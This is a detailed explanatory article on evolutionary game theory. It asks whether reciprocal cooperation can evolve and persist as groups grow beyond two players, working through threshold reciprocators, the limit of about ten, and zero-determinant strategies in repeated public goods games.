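# Whether cooperation survives in groups larger than two: evolutionary dynamics of multiplayer social dilemmas

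## From two players to many: the games and what "survive" means

Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviour spreads in a population when the success of each behaviour depends on what others do. Individuals carry fixed strategies and receive payoffs from their interactions, rather than reasoning about their own interests as players do in classical game theory. Strategies with higher payoffs become more common, either because their carriers leave more offspring or because others copy them. John Maynard Smith and George Price formalised the theory in the 1970s, and researchers have since applied it to cells, animals and human societies.

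The best-known problem in evolutionary game theory is cooperation, in which one individual gives something up so that others benefit. When animals hunt together and split the prey equally regardless of effort, each hunter has a reason to hold back. For two individuals who meet repeatedly, the theory has a well-developed answer called direct reciprocity, in which I help you today because you may help me tomorrow. But many dilemmas involve more than two parties, and researchers disagree about how much of that answer holds for three, ten or a thousand. They disagree partly about the games and partly about what "survive" means.

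### Two players

The standard model of cooperation between two players is the prisoner's dilemma. In its simplest form, each player either cooperates, paying a cost c so that the other receives a benefit b (with b greater than c), or defects and does nothing. Two cooperators earn b − c each and two defectors earn 0. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator earns −c and the defector earns b. A player therefore earns c more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does.

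Now take a very large, well-mixed population, meaning one in which partners meet at random, so that nobody meets their own type more often than chance gives. If a share x of the population cooperates, a cooperator expects bx − c and a defector expects bx. Replicator dynamics is the equation by which a strategy's share grows when it earns more than the population average. With f_C and f_D for the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors, it reads

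dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_C − f_D) = −c x(1 − x).

The right-hand side is negative for every mixture, so defection spreads until no cooperators are left. The average payoff, (b − c)x, falls throughout.

Cooperation can survive when the game is repeated. Suppose that after each round the same two players meet again with probability w, so that they play 1/(1 − w) rounds on average. Tit-for-tat, the strategy that won two computer tournaments run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. Two tit-for-tat players each earn (b − c)/(1 − w) on average over the whole game. A defector who meets a tit-for-tat player earns b in the first round and nothing afterwards. Defectors cannot invade a population of tit-for-tat players if (b − c)/(1 − w) exceeds b, which simplifies to w > c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, the chance of another round must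 be greater than one in three.

The same payoffs work against tit-for-tat when it is rare. A lone tit-for-tat player among defectors loses c to every partner and gets nothing back. Selection favours the strategy only above a critical mass, the share at which both types earn the same. Gokhale and Traulsen (2014), in *Evolutionary multiplayer games*, a review of the theory, give the general formula for such a balance point, and for tit-for-tat against defectors it comes to

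critical mass = c(1 − w) / (w(b − c)).

With b = 3 and c = 1, that is half the population if the game lasts two rounds on average, about 5.6% if it lasts ten, and about 0.5% if it lasts a hundred.

Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton pointed out in 1981 that a little clustering lets tit-for-tat overcome this barrier. If the few newcomers have a fraction p of their meetings with each other and the rest with defectors, each newcomer earns p(b − c)/(1 − w) − (1 − p)c on average. The defectors, who almost never meet a newcomer, earn practically 0. The cluster therefore grows if p is larger than c(1 − w)/(b − cw). For b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9, this is one meeting in 21, or about 4.8%. This condition is much easier to meet than the critical mass of 5.6% for the same game, because the critical mass is a share of the entire population, whereas p is a share of the newcomers' own meetings. A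 handful of neighbours or relatives can reach it in a population of millions.

Tit-for-tat handles mistakes badly. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the two retaliate in turn until another mistake breaks the pattern. Generous tit-for-tat avoids this by cooperating after every cooperation and, with some probability, after a defection. That probability is usually 1 − c/b in the literature. Win-stay lose-shift repeats its own last move if the partner cooperated and changes it otherwise. After an accidental defection, both players defect for one round, then both switch back to cooperation because their partner defected. But win-stay lose-shift cooperates with an unconditional defector every second round, so in a long game it resists defectors only if b is more than twice c.

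No single strategy takes over permanently. In *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games*, Hilbe, Wu and colleagues (2015) describe a typical sequence in which tit-for-tat invades defectors, more forgiving strategies replace tit-for-tat, unconditional cooperators replace those, and defectors then invade again.

### Groups of any size

In a symmetric game it does not matter who the cooperators are, only how many there are. So a player in a group of n needs just two lists of payoffs: a_j for cooperating and b_j for defecting when j of the other n − 1 members cooperate. (With a subscript, b is a payoff; alone, it is still the benefit in the prisoner's dilemma.) For a pair, a_1 = b − c, a_0 = −c, b_1 = b and b_0 = 0. *Zero-determinant alliances in multiplayer social dilemmas* (2014) applies this notation to social dilemmas with any number of players, and Hilbe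 and colleagues use it with three conditions that make a game a social dilemma:

1. Everyone prefers the others to cooperate: a_{j+1} ≥ a_j and b_{j+1} ≥ b_j.
2. Within a mixed group, defectors earn more than cooperators: b_{j+1} > a_j.
3. Full cooperation beats full defection: a_{n−1} > b_0.

The middle condition compares the payoffs of a cooperator and a defector in the same group. If the group has j + 1 cooperators, each cooperator sees j others cooperating and each defector sees j + 1. The condition does not establish whether a cooperator would gain by switching, which requires b_j > a_j. Broom, Pattni and Rychtář (2018), in *Generalized Social Dilemmas*, treat the two comparisons separately. They call a game a "social dilemma" only if both inequalities hold for all groups, and a "relaxed" social dilemma if they hold only for some.

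In the volunteer's dilemma, cooperation need not die out even though defectors do better than cooperators within every mixed group. One volunteer is enough to secure a benefit for everybody, and each volunteer bears a cost smaller than that benefit. A player who leaves the job to somebody else earns more than the volunteer, but if nobody else volunteers, a player does better by volunteering.

The most widely used group game has no such loophole. Experimental economists introduced the public goods game, and the review *Dynamical processes and emergent behaviors in multiplex networks* (2026) treats it as the best-known game with many players. In the linear version each cooperator pays c into a common pot, a factor r multiplies the total, and all n members split the result equally, including those who paid nothing. The payoffs are

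a_j = rc(j + 1)/n − c and b_j = rcj/n.

Subtracting one payoff from the other shows that a player who defects instead of cooperating gains c(1 − r/n) in a single round, however many others cooperate. The ratio r/n, the return per contribution, is what contributors get back from each unit they put in; economists call it the marginal per-capita return. If r is less than n, contributing lowers the contributor's own payoff, and if r is more than 1, a group of contributors does better than a group of defectors. When r is between 1 and n, the game is the prisoner's dilemma for groups of any size. With n = 2 it is the two-player game above, with a benefit of rc/2 and a net cost of c(1 − r/2).

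When n = 5, r = 3 and c = 1, each unit a player contributes becomes three, and every member, including the contributor, receives 0.6 units.

| Cooperators in the group | Each cooperator earns | A cooperator who defected instead would earn | Each defector earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 6 |
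| 4 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 8 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.4 | – | 10 |

Defectors earn exactly 1 more than cooperators in the same group, since they receive the same share without contributing. A cooperator who stops contributing gains only 0.4, because they also lose the 0.6 that their contribution returned to them. The other four members lose 0.6 each, or 2.4 in total. A lone contributor ends up below zero, while two contributors each earn slightly more than they would if nobody contributed. In both cases, a contributor would do better by stopping.

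Replicator dynamics extends directly to larger groups. In a very large population that forms groups at random, the number of cooperators among a player's n − 1 partners follows a binomial distribution with mean (n − 1)x. Average payoffs are the a_j and b_j weighted by these probabilities. For the linear public goods game the weights drop out, the difference f_C − f_D equals −c(1 − r/n) at every x, and cooperators disappear just as they do in pairs. In a single round in a well-mixed population, larger groups therefore have no special effect, except that a fixed r spread over more people makes r/n smaller and defection more tempting.

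Three other things do change once a third player joins. First, a player can no longer retaliate against one defector alone, because withholding the next contribution also hurts every cooperator in the group. *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* describes the individual in such a game as having "very limited control over co-players". Second, payoffs need not be linear. Each further contribution may add more than the one before, or less, or nothing until the group reaches a threshold, and Broom and colleagues treat all these cases. Third, an n-player game can have as many as n − 1 mixed equilibria, while a two-player game has at most one. However, Gokhale and Traulsen report that a three-player game with randomly drawn payoffs has two mixed equilibria only about 14% of the time.

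Some of these equilibria are stable mixtures, in which cooperators and defectors coexist and selection restores the mix after a small disturbance. Others are critical masses, and selection pushes the population away from them. The repeated prisoner's dilemma with tit-for-tat and defectors has only a critical mass.

### Three meanings of "survive"

One meaning of "survive" is that cooperation is stable once it is common. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if no mutant can displace it by selection when nearly everyone already uses it. The condition w > c/b tests for this kind of stability, and the result depends on which mutants one considers. Tit-for-tat players can hold off defectors, but among themselves they earn no more than unconditional cooperators do. Unconditional cooperators may therefore become more common by chance, until defectors have someone to exploit. Evolutionary stability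 also assumes a very large population. Gokhale and Traulsen note that in small populations the classical stability condition is neither necessary nor sufficient.

Whether cooperation can spread when rare is a separate question. Tit-for-tat cannot do so unless its players cluster or chance raises their numbers past the critical mass. For finite populations, theorists measure this effect of chance by the fixation probability, the probability that a single mutant's strategy takes over the whole population.

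The last meaning of "survive" is how common cooperation is over the long run, when mutation keeps introducing new strategies and chance affects which ones spread. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* measures how often a population uses each strategy and the resulting average cooperation rate. An unstable strategy can still do well by this measure if it returns quickly after each collapse.

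Studies often disagree about whether cooperation survives in larger groups because they use "survive" in different senses. Hilbe and colleagues studied an infinitely repeated linear public goods game with five strategies, including a generous one that always contributes after a round in which everyone contributed and partly forgives those who did not. Once common, the version they simulated can resist a lone defector in groups of up to five, but not in groups of seven or more. When rare, a generous player earns less than the surrounding defectors at every group size. Over the long run, with mutation, generous players were still the most common of the five types in groups smaller than six, because other reciprocators, who earn as much as the defectors around them, drifted in and made it possible for generous players to spread. In a group of four, generosity therefore survives in the first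 and third senses, but not the second.

Many earlier studies of pairs found that reciprocity produced a lot of cooperation only if the cost of helping was low relative to the benefit. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, attributes this to the small populations and rare mutations that those studies typically assumed. In his simulations of endlessly repeated two-player games, a population of 100 with one mutation per 10,000 updates stayed at low payoffs in many prisoner's dilemmas. A population of 1,000 with one mutation per 100 updates reached the maximum payoff in all of them. Cooperation stayed high even when the cost was 99.7% of the benefit.

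Frequent mutation shortens the periods of defection, because a few tit-for-tat-like players soon appear among the defectors and form a cluster. In a large population it also lengthens the periods of cooperation, because a varied community of reciprocators drifts more slowly towards unconditional cooperation. However, Nowak's mutants tend towards extreme rules, which cooperate almost always or almost never after a given outcome. When he drew them uniformly instead, the process worked much less well.

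Nowak's estimate of how much of the time a population of pairs spends cooperating is much higher than earlier ones, but the condition w > c/b is unchanged. In an endless game, any cost below the benefit satisfies that condition, so a lack of stability against defectors did not limit cooperation in the earlier simulations.

*Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games* (Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi, 2026) extends the two-player theory to games with more than two possible actions. It identifies every symmetric equilibrium among strategies that respond only to the opponent's last move. The paper also simulates populations of 100 whose members could choose a partial form of cooperation that required a smaller sacrifice. Even though each game had only two players, the populations mostly settled on partial cooperation while the benefit of full cooperation was modest,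 and moved to full cooperation as that benefit grew.

Both 2026 papers cover only two players, which makes comparisons across the literature awkward. When Hilbe and colleagues let groups evolve any strategy that depends only on the last round, they assumed mutations so rare that each mutant either takes over or dies out before the next one appears. Their finding that larger groups earn less rests on a fair comparison, since they changed only group size. But comparing their groups with Nowak's pairs would attribute to group size a difference that may come partly from population size and mutation rate.

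## The case that reciprocity weakens as groups grow

A tit-for-tat player copies its partner's last move. In a group of ten, a player has nine last moves to respond to, some cooperative and some not, so the rule has to be adapted before it can be tested. In the late 1980s, N. V. Joshi and then Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson adapted it in much the same way. They found that reciprocity that works well in pairs gets rapidly harder to establish as groups grow.

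The economist Mancur Olson had made the related claim in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that the larger a group is, the further it falls short of supplying the best amount of a collective good. The sociologist Pamela Oliver objects that empirical findings conflict with this, which she finds unsurprising because larger groups have more resources and more potential contributors.

### From one rule to a family

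Joshi (1987), in *Evolution of cooperation by reciprocation within structured demes*, replaced tit-for-tat with a set of rules that vary in strictness. Players who follow them, called threshold reciprocators, cooperate in the first round and afterwards only if at least k of the other n − 1 members cooperated in the previous round. The most lenient rule has k = 1 and the strictest has k = n − 1. In a pair, both are ordinary tit-for-tat.

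In a group of five with four reciprocators and one defector, the outcome depends on how strict the reciprocators are. Under the strictest rule, they cooperate only if everyone else did in the previous round, so all four stop after the first round and lose the benefits of helping each other for the rest of the game. Under the softest rule, one other cooperator is enough, so they carry on and the defector benefits in every round without ever cooperating. Even two soft reciprocators among three defectors would carry on, because each would see the other cooperate.

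Reciprocators in groups of three or more must choose how much defection to tolerate, a choice that doesn't arise in pairs. A strict rule limits their losses to defectors but destroys cooperation among the reciprocators themselves, while a soft rule preserves that cooperation but allows greater losses.

### How common strict reciprocators must be

Joshi modeled competition between the strictest rule and unconditional defection in an infinite population that forms new groups at random each generation. A player's payoff in a round is the average of what they would earn in separate two-player games with each other group member. He scaled the payoffs so that a defector earns 1 against a cooperator, two cooperators earn C each, two defectors earn S each, and a cooperator earns 0 against a defector, with 1 > C > S > 0. The game lasts T rounds on average.

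Let x be the share of strict reciprocators. In the first round a reciprocator earns xC on average and a defector earns x + (1 − x)S. From the second round on, everybody defects and earns S, unless the whole group consists of reciprocators. A reciprocator finds themselves in such a group with probability x^(n−1), and then earns C instead. Over the whole game the averages are

reciprocator: xC + (T − 1)[S + x^(n−1)(C − S)]

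defector: x + (1 − x)S + (T − 1)S.

The two are equal when

x^(n−1) (T − 1)(C − S) = x(1 − S − C) + S.

The left side is what reciprocators gain from being in groups without a defector, and the right side is what they lose in the first round. The solution is the critical mass of strict reciprocators. Group size has a large effect because it is an exponent on x, which is less than 1. The table uses C = 0.65 and S = 0.05.

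| Group size n | Critical mass if T = 5 | Chance, at that critical mass, that all of a player's companions reciprocate | Critical mass if T = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.4% | 2.4% | 0.02% |
| 3 | 22% | 4.8% | 1.3% |
| 5 | 55% | 8.9% | 13% |
| 10 | 79% | 12% | 44% |
| 20 | 90% | 13% | 69% |

The second column follows from the third. For the gains to cover the first-round loss, a reciprocator needs some minimum chance of landing in a perfect group. With these payoffs, that minimum levels off at only about 15% in very large groups. But for nineteen randomly chosen companions all to be reciprocators even 13% of the time, about nine people in ten must already be reciprocators.

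Longer games help reciprocity much less in larger groups than in pairs. Increasing the number of rounds from 5 to 500 divides the critical mass of reciprocators by more than a hundred in pairs, but only lowers it from 79% to 44% in groups of ten.

This does not depend on Joshi's way of averaging payoffs. For the linear public goods game of the previous section, the same steps give

x^(n−1) = (1 − r/n) / ((T − 1)(r − 1)),

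which for n = 2 is the critical mass of tit-for-tat given there. With r = 3 and ten rounds, strict reciprocators need 39% of the population in groups of five, 70% in groups of ten and 97% in groups of a hundred. (Here r stays fixed, so part of the rise comes from the falling return per contribution.)

In Joshi's game, the strictest rule is still stable once it is common. When everyone else follows it, a lone defector earns 1 in the first round and S in each later round, while reciprocators in other groups earn C in every round. Defectors therefore fail to invade whenever TC > 1 + (T − 1)S. This condition does not depend on group size, and with the payoffs above, an average of two rounds is enough to meet it. So strict reciprocity can persist in a group of a thousand once it is common, but it has almost no prospect of becoming common.

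Even that stability weakens under other assumptions. *Subduing always defecting mutants by multiplayer reactive strategies* (2021) studies finite populations whose players follow reactive rules defined by two probabilities of cooperating, instead of being certain to stop or continue. With the ratio of benefit to cost held at 1.5, fewer rules can resist defectors as groups grow from two players to three, four and twenty, and those that still can need a longer game, meaning a higher continuation probability w. In groups of three, more rules resisted defectors in populations of 1,000 than in populations of 6, 10 or 100.

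### Why softer rules reach only a mixture

Softer rules allow cooperation to continue despite one defector, but a soft reciprocator does better than a defector would in the same position only under limited conditions.

Suppose exactly k of a player's companions are reciprocators with threshold k. If the player reciprocates too, each of the k + 1 sees k others cooperating, so they all continue. If the player defects, each reciprocator sees only k − 1 others cooperating and stops. The player is pivotal in this group because their choice decides whether cooperation continues. With fewer reciprocators, cooperation collapses whatever the player does, and with more, it continues even if the player defects, so defecting gives a higher payoff. A soft rule can therefore beat defection only if its follower's gains in groups where they are pivotal outweigh their losses in all other groups.

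Soft rules lose when nearly everyone defects, because hardly any group has k reciprocators. They also lose when nearly everyone reciprocates, because groups then have more than k reciprocators and nobody is pivotal, so a lone defector earns 1 per round while the rest earn C. Either defectors win from every starting point, or there are two equilibria in between, a critical mass of reciprocators and, above it, a stable mixture of reciprocators and defectors. Joshi's three-player example, with C = 0.6 and S = 0.2, has both outcomes. Defectors always win in a game of ten rounds, but in a game of forty, reciprocators spread once they are about 3% of the population and stop at about 30%.

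For a group of five with the payoffs of the earlier table and five rounds, the four possible rules compare as follows.

| Companions who must cooperate (k) | Critical mass | Share of reciprocators the population then settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 12% |
| 2 | 15% | 41% |
| 3 | 33% | 76% |
| 4 | 55% | 100% |

The softest rule needs less than a tenth of the critical mass of the strictest. Joshi lists a dozen such cases, but the advantage is not always this large. In one case, with five players and k = 3, the soft rule needs 50% and the strictest 59%. A soft rule is also not always available, because for many payoffs no stable mixture exists, even in endless games where the strictest rule would be safe once common. Where a stable mixture does exist, it can bring little benefit. At 12% reciprocators, the population in the table gets only about 9% of the gain from full cooperation.

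Larger groups shrink the range of payoffs for which a mixture exists, because each player is pivotal less often. Under a rule that requires cooperation from half of one's companions, a player is pivotal when exactly half of them are reciprocators. The chance of this is highest when reciprocators are half the population, and Joshi gives that maximum as 31% with six companions, 27% with eight and 25% with ten. With twenty it is 18%. Players in larger groups therefore spend more time in groups where cooperation collapses or where defecting would have earned more. For the payoffs in the table, reciprocators who require two of four companions to cooperate settle at 41% of the population, while those who require five of ten die out from any starting share.

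In the linear public goods game, a contributor earns more than zero in a round only if the group has more than n/r contributors. Boyd, Schonmann and Vicente (2014), in *Hunter–Gatherer population structure and the evolution of contingent cooperation*, consider groups of ten in which reciprocators keep contributing as long as three members contribute. If r is 2, contributors come out ahead only when there are more than five of them. Three reciprocators who sustain each other's contributions therefore lose in every round, and a longer game only increases their loss. The threshold for continuing has to be low enough for groups to meet it, but high enough that reciprocators stop when there are too few contributors for them to gain.

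### A ladder of stricter rules

Joshi noticed that the rules might work in sequence. The softest rule has the lowest critical mass, so it could enter a population of defectors first. If it settles at a share high enough for the next stricter rule to spread, that rule could take over, and so on until the strictest rule removes the last defectors.

His example has four players, C = 0.85, S = 0.05 and exactly two rounds. Against defectors alone, the softest rule needs 13% and settles at 28%. The middle rule needs 26% and settles at 79%, and the strictest needs 50% and takes everything. Each rule carries the population past the starting point of the next. (In the table for groups of five this fails at the first step, because the softest rule stops at 12% and the next one needs 15%.)

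The stricter newcomers must also earn more than the soft reciprocators they are joining. In a group of three, the two types differ only when their companions are a soft reciprocator and a defector. The strict player quits after the first round, while a soft player in the same position cooperates once more. The strict player therefore gains in round two but then permanently loses the soft companion's help, so it comes out ahead only if the game ends soon. Joshi found that this never happens when the number of rounds is random, with a constant chance of continuing. When the number of rounds is fixed, it happens only for an extremely small range of payoffs. Even then, the players must not know which round is the last, or they would defect in it. Joshi described the ladder as a possibility of considerable interest, but his results suggest that it would rarely work.

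### Boyd and Richerson, and the limit of about ten

Boyd and Richerson's *The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups* (1988) became the usual reference for the claim that reciprocity works only in small groups. They studied the same kind of rule and asked in particular whether it could increase when rare if group members were related, as tit-for-tat can in pairs when its players are clustered.

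Nine years later, Richerson and Boyd (1997), in *The Evolution of Human Ultra-sociality*, summarised the result that reciprocity quickly becomes very hard to spread among unconditional defectors as groups get larger. In their example, reciprocators in a group of ten cooperate only if at least five others do. When reciprocators are rare, a group will almost never contain enough of them. If they are 1% of the population and groups form at random, a reciprocator finds five or more others among its nine companions in about one group in 80 million, whereas in a pair its partner is a reciprocator one time in a hundred. Even if reciprocators are 10% of the population, only about one group of ten in 1,100 gives a reciprocator enough others.

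Relatedness raises these odds, but a newcomer to a larger group needs several relatives in it, not just the one needed in a pair. Citing the 1988 paper, Henrich and Boyd (2001) write in *Why People Punish Defectors* that selection is unlikely to favour cooperation in groups larger than about ten unless relatedness is very high, a limit that later authors tend to repeat. They add that in groups of 100 or 1,000, cooperation is "virtually impossible to evolve or maintain with only reciprocity and kinship".

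The threshold of ten is best treated as a rule of thumb, because the critical mass in Joshi's equation rises smoothly with group size from pairs upwards and also depends on the payoffs and the length of the game. The "or maintain" part of the claim is also too strong for the strictest rule, which Joshi found resists defectors at any group size.

Richerson and Boyd added an argument from other species. Large societies have made humans so successful that, if reciprocity were enough to build them, they should be common among our primate relatives. They are not, and the two concluded that some other process, in their view competition between groups with different cultures, must account for large-scale human cooperation. The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of group size, however, because, as Boyd and colleagues point out, reciprocity is very rare among group-living vertebrates even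 in pairs, where the theory predicts it much more readily.

### What the argument assumes

The models behind this position share some restrictive assumptions, most of which critics have challenged. One is that players either cooperate fully or not at all. *Revisiting "The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups"* describes the pessimistic view as a long-standing consensus and attributes it partly to this assumption. But even in the paper's own model, where players can adjust how much they contribute, reciprocators can invade defectors only under unusual conditions.

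The result also depends on how groups form. Joshi called random grouping unrealistic and expected his thresholds to fall if like tended to meet like. Boyd and Richerson's 1988 model did allow for relatives, but it treated each companion's relatedness to a player as independent of the others'. Boyd and different co-authors later called this implausible, because if two members of a group share a gene by common descent, the others are more likely to share it too. Reciprocators would then be grouped together more often than the 1988 model allowed, so it underestimated their chances, though by the revised estimate groups still have to be small.

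*The role of reciprocity (2012)*, a short essay on a blog about cultural evolution, raises a more basic objection. It quotes the 1988 paper's conclusion, "Reciprocity is likely to evolve only when reciprocating groups are quite small", and disputes its relevance, arguing that most real reciprocity is between two people who know each other and remember how they have treated one another. Each person has many such relationships, which overlap with other people's, and the result can be cooperation throughout a very large population without any group game.

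Reciprocity between pairs seems able to sustain favours, loans and dinner invitations even in large groups, and the models of Joshi and of Boyd and Richerson do not rule this out. Richerson and Boyd expected socially intelligent people to manage many pairwise arrangements. They were more doubtful about chains, in which you help me, I help a third person and the help eventually returns to you. In 1989 they had modelled such chains with groups arranged in a ring, and found that this arrangement helped cooperation, but not much.

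The complaint also leaves out the cases that motivated the group models. An irrigation canal or a village's defence benefits all the residents, including those who did no work. A farmer who resents one idle neighbour can refuse to lend him tools, which is ordinary tit-for-tat and does not harm the other neighbours. If the farmer stops digging the canal instead, all the neighbours get less water.

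## Why one player's influence over the others shrinks

Joshi's reciprocators could respond to a round only by continuing to cooperate or by stopping. Since 2012 theorists have tested much richer strategies, and these also have difficulty in large groups, so the simplicity of Joshi's rule does not seem to be the only cause.

The richer set consists of memory-one strategies, which give a probability of cooperating for each possible outcome of the last round. In a group of n, such a strategy has 2n probabilities, one for each combination of the player's own last move and the number of others who cooperated, so a group of five requires ten. Threshold reciprocators are a special case in which every probability is 0 or 1.

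### What a single player can enforce

In 2012 the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that some memory-one strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma let a player fix a linear relation between the two players' long-run payoffs, whatever the opponent does. They called these zero-determinant strategies, after a determinant that becomes zero in their proof. Pan, Hao and colleagues (2015), in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Public Goods Game*, and *Zero-determinant alliances in multiplayer social dilemmas* extended the idea to groups by separate routes. In a group, the player enforces

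co-players' average payoff = s × own payoff + (1 − s) × l.

The baseline l is what each player earns if the whole group uses the strategy. The slope s is how much the co-players' average payoff changes when the player's own payoff changes by one unit.

The simplest example is proportional tit-for-tat, which cooperates with a probability equal to the share of the others who cooperated in the last round. In the linear public goods game, payoffs within a group differ only by the cost c that contributors pay. If a proportional tit-for-tat player defects while j of the n − 1 others cooperate, the player earns cj/(n − 1) more than the others' average, and the player's probability of cooperating rises from 0 to j/(n − 1). If the player cooperates while some others defect, the player earns less than their average, and the probability falls from 1 to j/(n − 1). In both cases, the change in probability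 equals the player's lead divided by c, with a deficit counted as a negative lead. Because a probability stays between 0 and 1, its net change over any number of rounds is at most 1, so the player's expected accumulated lead or deficit is at most c. The average lead per round therefore approaches zero, and in the long run the player earns the same as the others' average. This is the relation above with s = 1.

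Other zero-determinant strategies differ from proportional tit-for-tat by being either extortionate or generous. An extortionate strategy has a baseline of 0, the payoff of mutual defection, and a slope between 0 and 1. With a slope of 0.8, the co-players earn on average 80% of what the extortioner earns. A generous strategy has a baseline of rc − c, the payoff of full cooperation. With the same slope, whenever the group falls short of full cooperation, the co-players' average loss relative to this baseline is 80% of the generous player's loss. Unconditional cooperation and defection are also zero-determinant strategies in the linear public goods game, with the lowest slopes possible there for their baselines.

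A single player's power over the others falls as the group grows. In a pair, an extortioner can claim any multiple of the partner's payoff. In a public goods game with r = 1.5, the largest multiple is 6 in a group of five and about 3.9 in a group of ten, and it approaches 3 as the group grows further. A player can also fix the others' average payoff, but only if the group size n is at most 2r/(r − 1), which is six players for r = 1.5 and three for r = 3. Pan and colleagues find this reassuring because it protects large groups from "a crafty egoist", but it equally limits anyone who wants to use the same power to sustain cooperation.

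### How much forgiveness a large group can afford

Generous strategies matter because proportional tit-for-tat does not correct mistakes. If one member of a cooperating group defects by accident, each of the n − 1 others defects in the next round with probability 1/(n − 1), which makes one new defection on average. The expected number of cooperators therefore stays the same from round to round, so the group has no tendency to return to full cooperation. In the generous version that Hilbe and colleagues simulated, the expected number of defectors falls by a fraction (1 − s)(r − 1) each round, which is a fifth when s = 0.8 and r = 2.

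But a generous player can also lose to a deliberate defector. To see when this happens, take a group of n − 1 generous players and one deviant. Let g be how far each generous player's payoff falls below full cooperation, and d how far the deviant's payoff falls below it. A generous player's co-players are n − 2 other generous players, who lose g each, and the deviant, who loses d. The enforced relation makes their average loss equal to s times the player's own:

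((n − 2)g + d)/(n − 1) = s g, and therefore d = [(n − 1)s − (n − 2)] g.

No group can average more than the payoff of full cooperation, which means that g cannot be negative. The outcome then depends on the sign of the bracket. If it is positive, the deviant loses whenever the generous players do, and cannot profit from any behaviour at all. If it is negative, every unit the generous players lose is a gain for the deviant. A generous strategy therefore resists defectors only if

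s > 1 − 1/(n − 1).

| Group size n | Slope a generous strategy must exceed | What a deviant loses for each unit a generous player loses, if s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.86 | −0.4 (a gain) |
| 10 | 0.89 | −0.8 (a gain) |
| 100 | 0.99 | −18.8 (a gain) |

One player's influence shrinks in larger groups because a generous player limits only the gap between their own payoff and the average payoff of the others. In a pair, that average is the deviant's payoff, so the limit applies directly to the deviant. In a group of eight with one deviant, the other seven players are all generous and earn the same low payoff, so the limit allows the deviant a gap seven times as large.

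When r = 2, c = 1 and the slope is 0.8, each player in a fully cooperative group earns 1 per round. A lone defector in a group of four earns 0.69, less than it would have earned by cooperating. In a group of eight, the defector earns 1.20 and the seven generous players earn 0.51 each.

The condition does not depend on the multiplication factor r, so a strategy that is too generous for its group still fails when the return is higher. In the previous section, larger groups made the thresholds harder to meet partly because the return per contribution fell when r stayed fixed, but here the number of players has a harmful effect by itself. The condition also covers every possible deviant, including players with long memories and complicated strategies.

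Stable generous strategies exist at every group size, but they must be nearly identical to proportional tit-for-tat and so share its weakness. In the version described above, a strategy at the limit of the condition reduces the number of defectors by a fraction (r − 1)/(n − 1) per round. With r = 2, that is 25% in a group of five, 11% in a group of ten and 1% in a group of a hundred. In a large group, strategies of this kind can either recover quickly from mistakes or deter defectors, but not both.

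Players can regain influence by acting together. *Zero-determinant alliances* considers k players who agree on the same strategy and together enforce a relation between their own average payoff and that of the outsiders. The upper limit on extortion disappears once the allies make up at least (r − 1)/r of the group, which is half for r = 2 and two thirds for r = 3. In simulated groups of seven with r = 3, where the outsiders played random memory-one strategies, large enough generous alliances earned more than fair or extortionate ones because they avoided long rounds of mutual retaliation. The model assumes that the allies have already agreed, and the paper does not explain how they would find each other or why they would stay.

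### Letting the strategies compete

Hilbe and colleagues tested what these conditions mean for an evolving population. They simulated 100 players who formed random groups, with r = 2 and c = 1. Players imitated others with a probability that rose with the difference in payoff, and on average once every thousand steps, a player switched to a random strategy. Players could use five strategies: unconditional defection, unconditional cooperation, proportional tit-for-tat, an extortionate strategy and a generous strategy, the last two both with a slope of 0.8.

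Strategies were added one at a time to a population of defectors playing in groups of four. With only defectors and generous players, cooperation never took hold. When the extortionate strategy was added, generous players took over.

Extortioners can become common among defectors by chance, because groups with only these two types earn nothing, so selection favours neither. Unlike defectors, extortioners sometimes cooperate when others do, so a newcomer who cooperates gets something back. By the paper's payoff formula, a lone generous player among three extortioners earns about 12% of the gain from full cooperation, while extortioners in other groups earn nothing. Selection then favours the generous player.

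In a group of eight, a lone generous player among extortioners has a negative payoff, and extortioners no longer help cooperation get started. If all players have the same slope s, solving the enforced relations shows that the generous player's payoff is [(n − 1)s − (n − 2)] times that of the extortioners, which is the same bracket as before. A generous strategy therefore needs the same slope to spread among extortioners as to resist defectors, and with s = 0.8 both become impossible at six players.

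Proportional tit-for-tat helped cooperation start in the same way that extortion did. Adding unconditional cooperators brought back the cycle of cooperation and defection. Generous players kept their long-run lead only in groups smaller than six. In larger groups, defectors and extortioners prevailed, and no other type spread in the runs with groups of eight.

A further experiment measured one player's influence by fixing that player's strategy and letting the other group members switch among the five strategies whenever a change raised their payoff. In small groups, a fixed reciprocator drew the others towards cooperation, while a fixed defector or unconditional cooperator drew them towards selfish strategies. In groups of eight, the others ended up with nearly the same mix of strategies whatever the fixed player did, except that unconditional cooperation always led them to defect. The fixed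 player earned less in larger groups under every strategy, and proportional tit-for-tat earned the most.

Five hand-picked strategies might leave out an important one, so the team repeated the analysis with all memory-one strategies, setting r at 2.4 and drawing ten million random mutants. Average payoffs were close to the maximum of 1.4 in small groups and fell as groups grew. The researchers also measured how often the population came close to each strategy, which would happen 1% of the time by chance. Generous strategies exceeded 1% only in small groups, while defectors and extortioners became more common as groups grew. All-or-None, which the next section discusses, exceeded 1% at every size tested, but its share fell from more than 20% in groups smaller than five to 12% in groups of seven.

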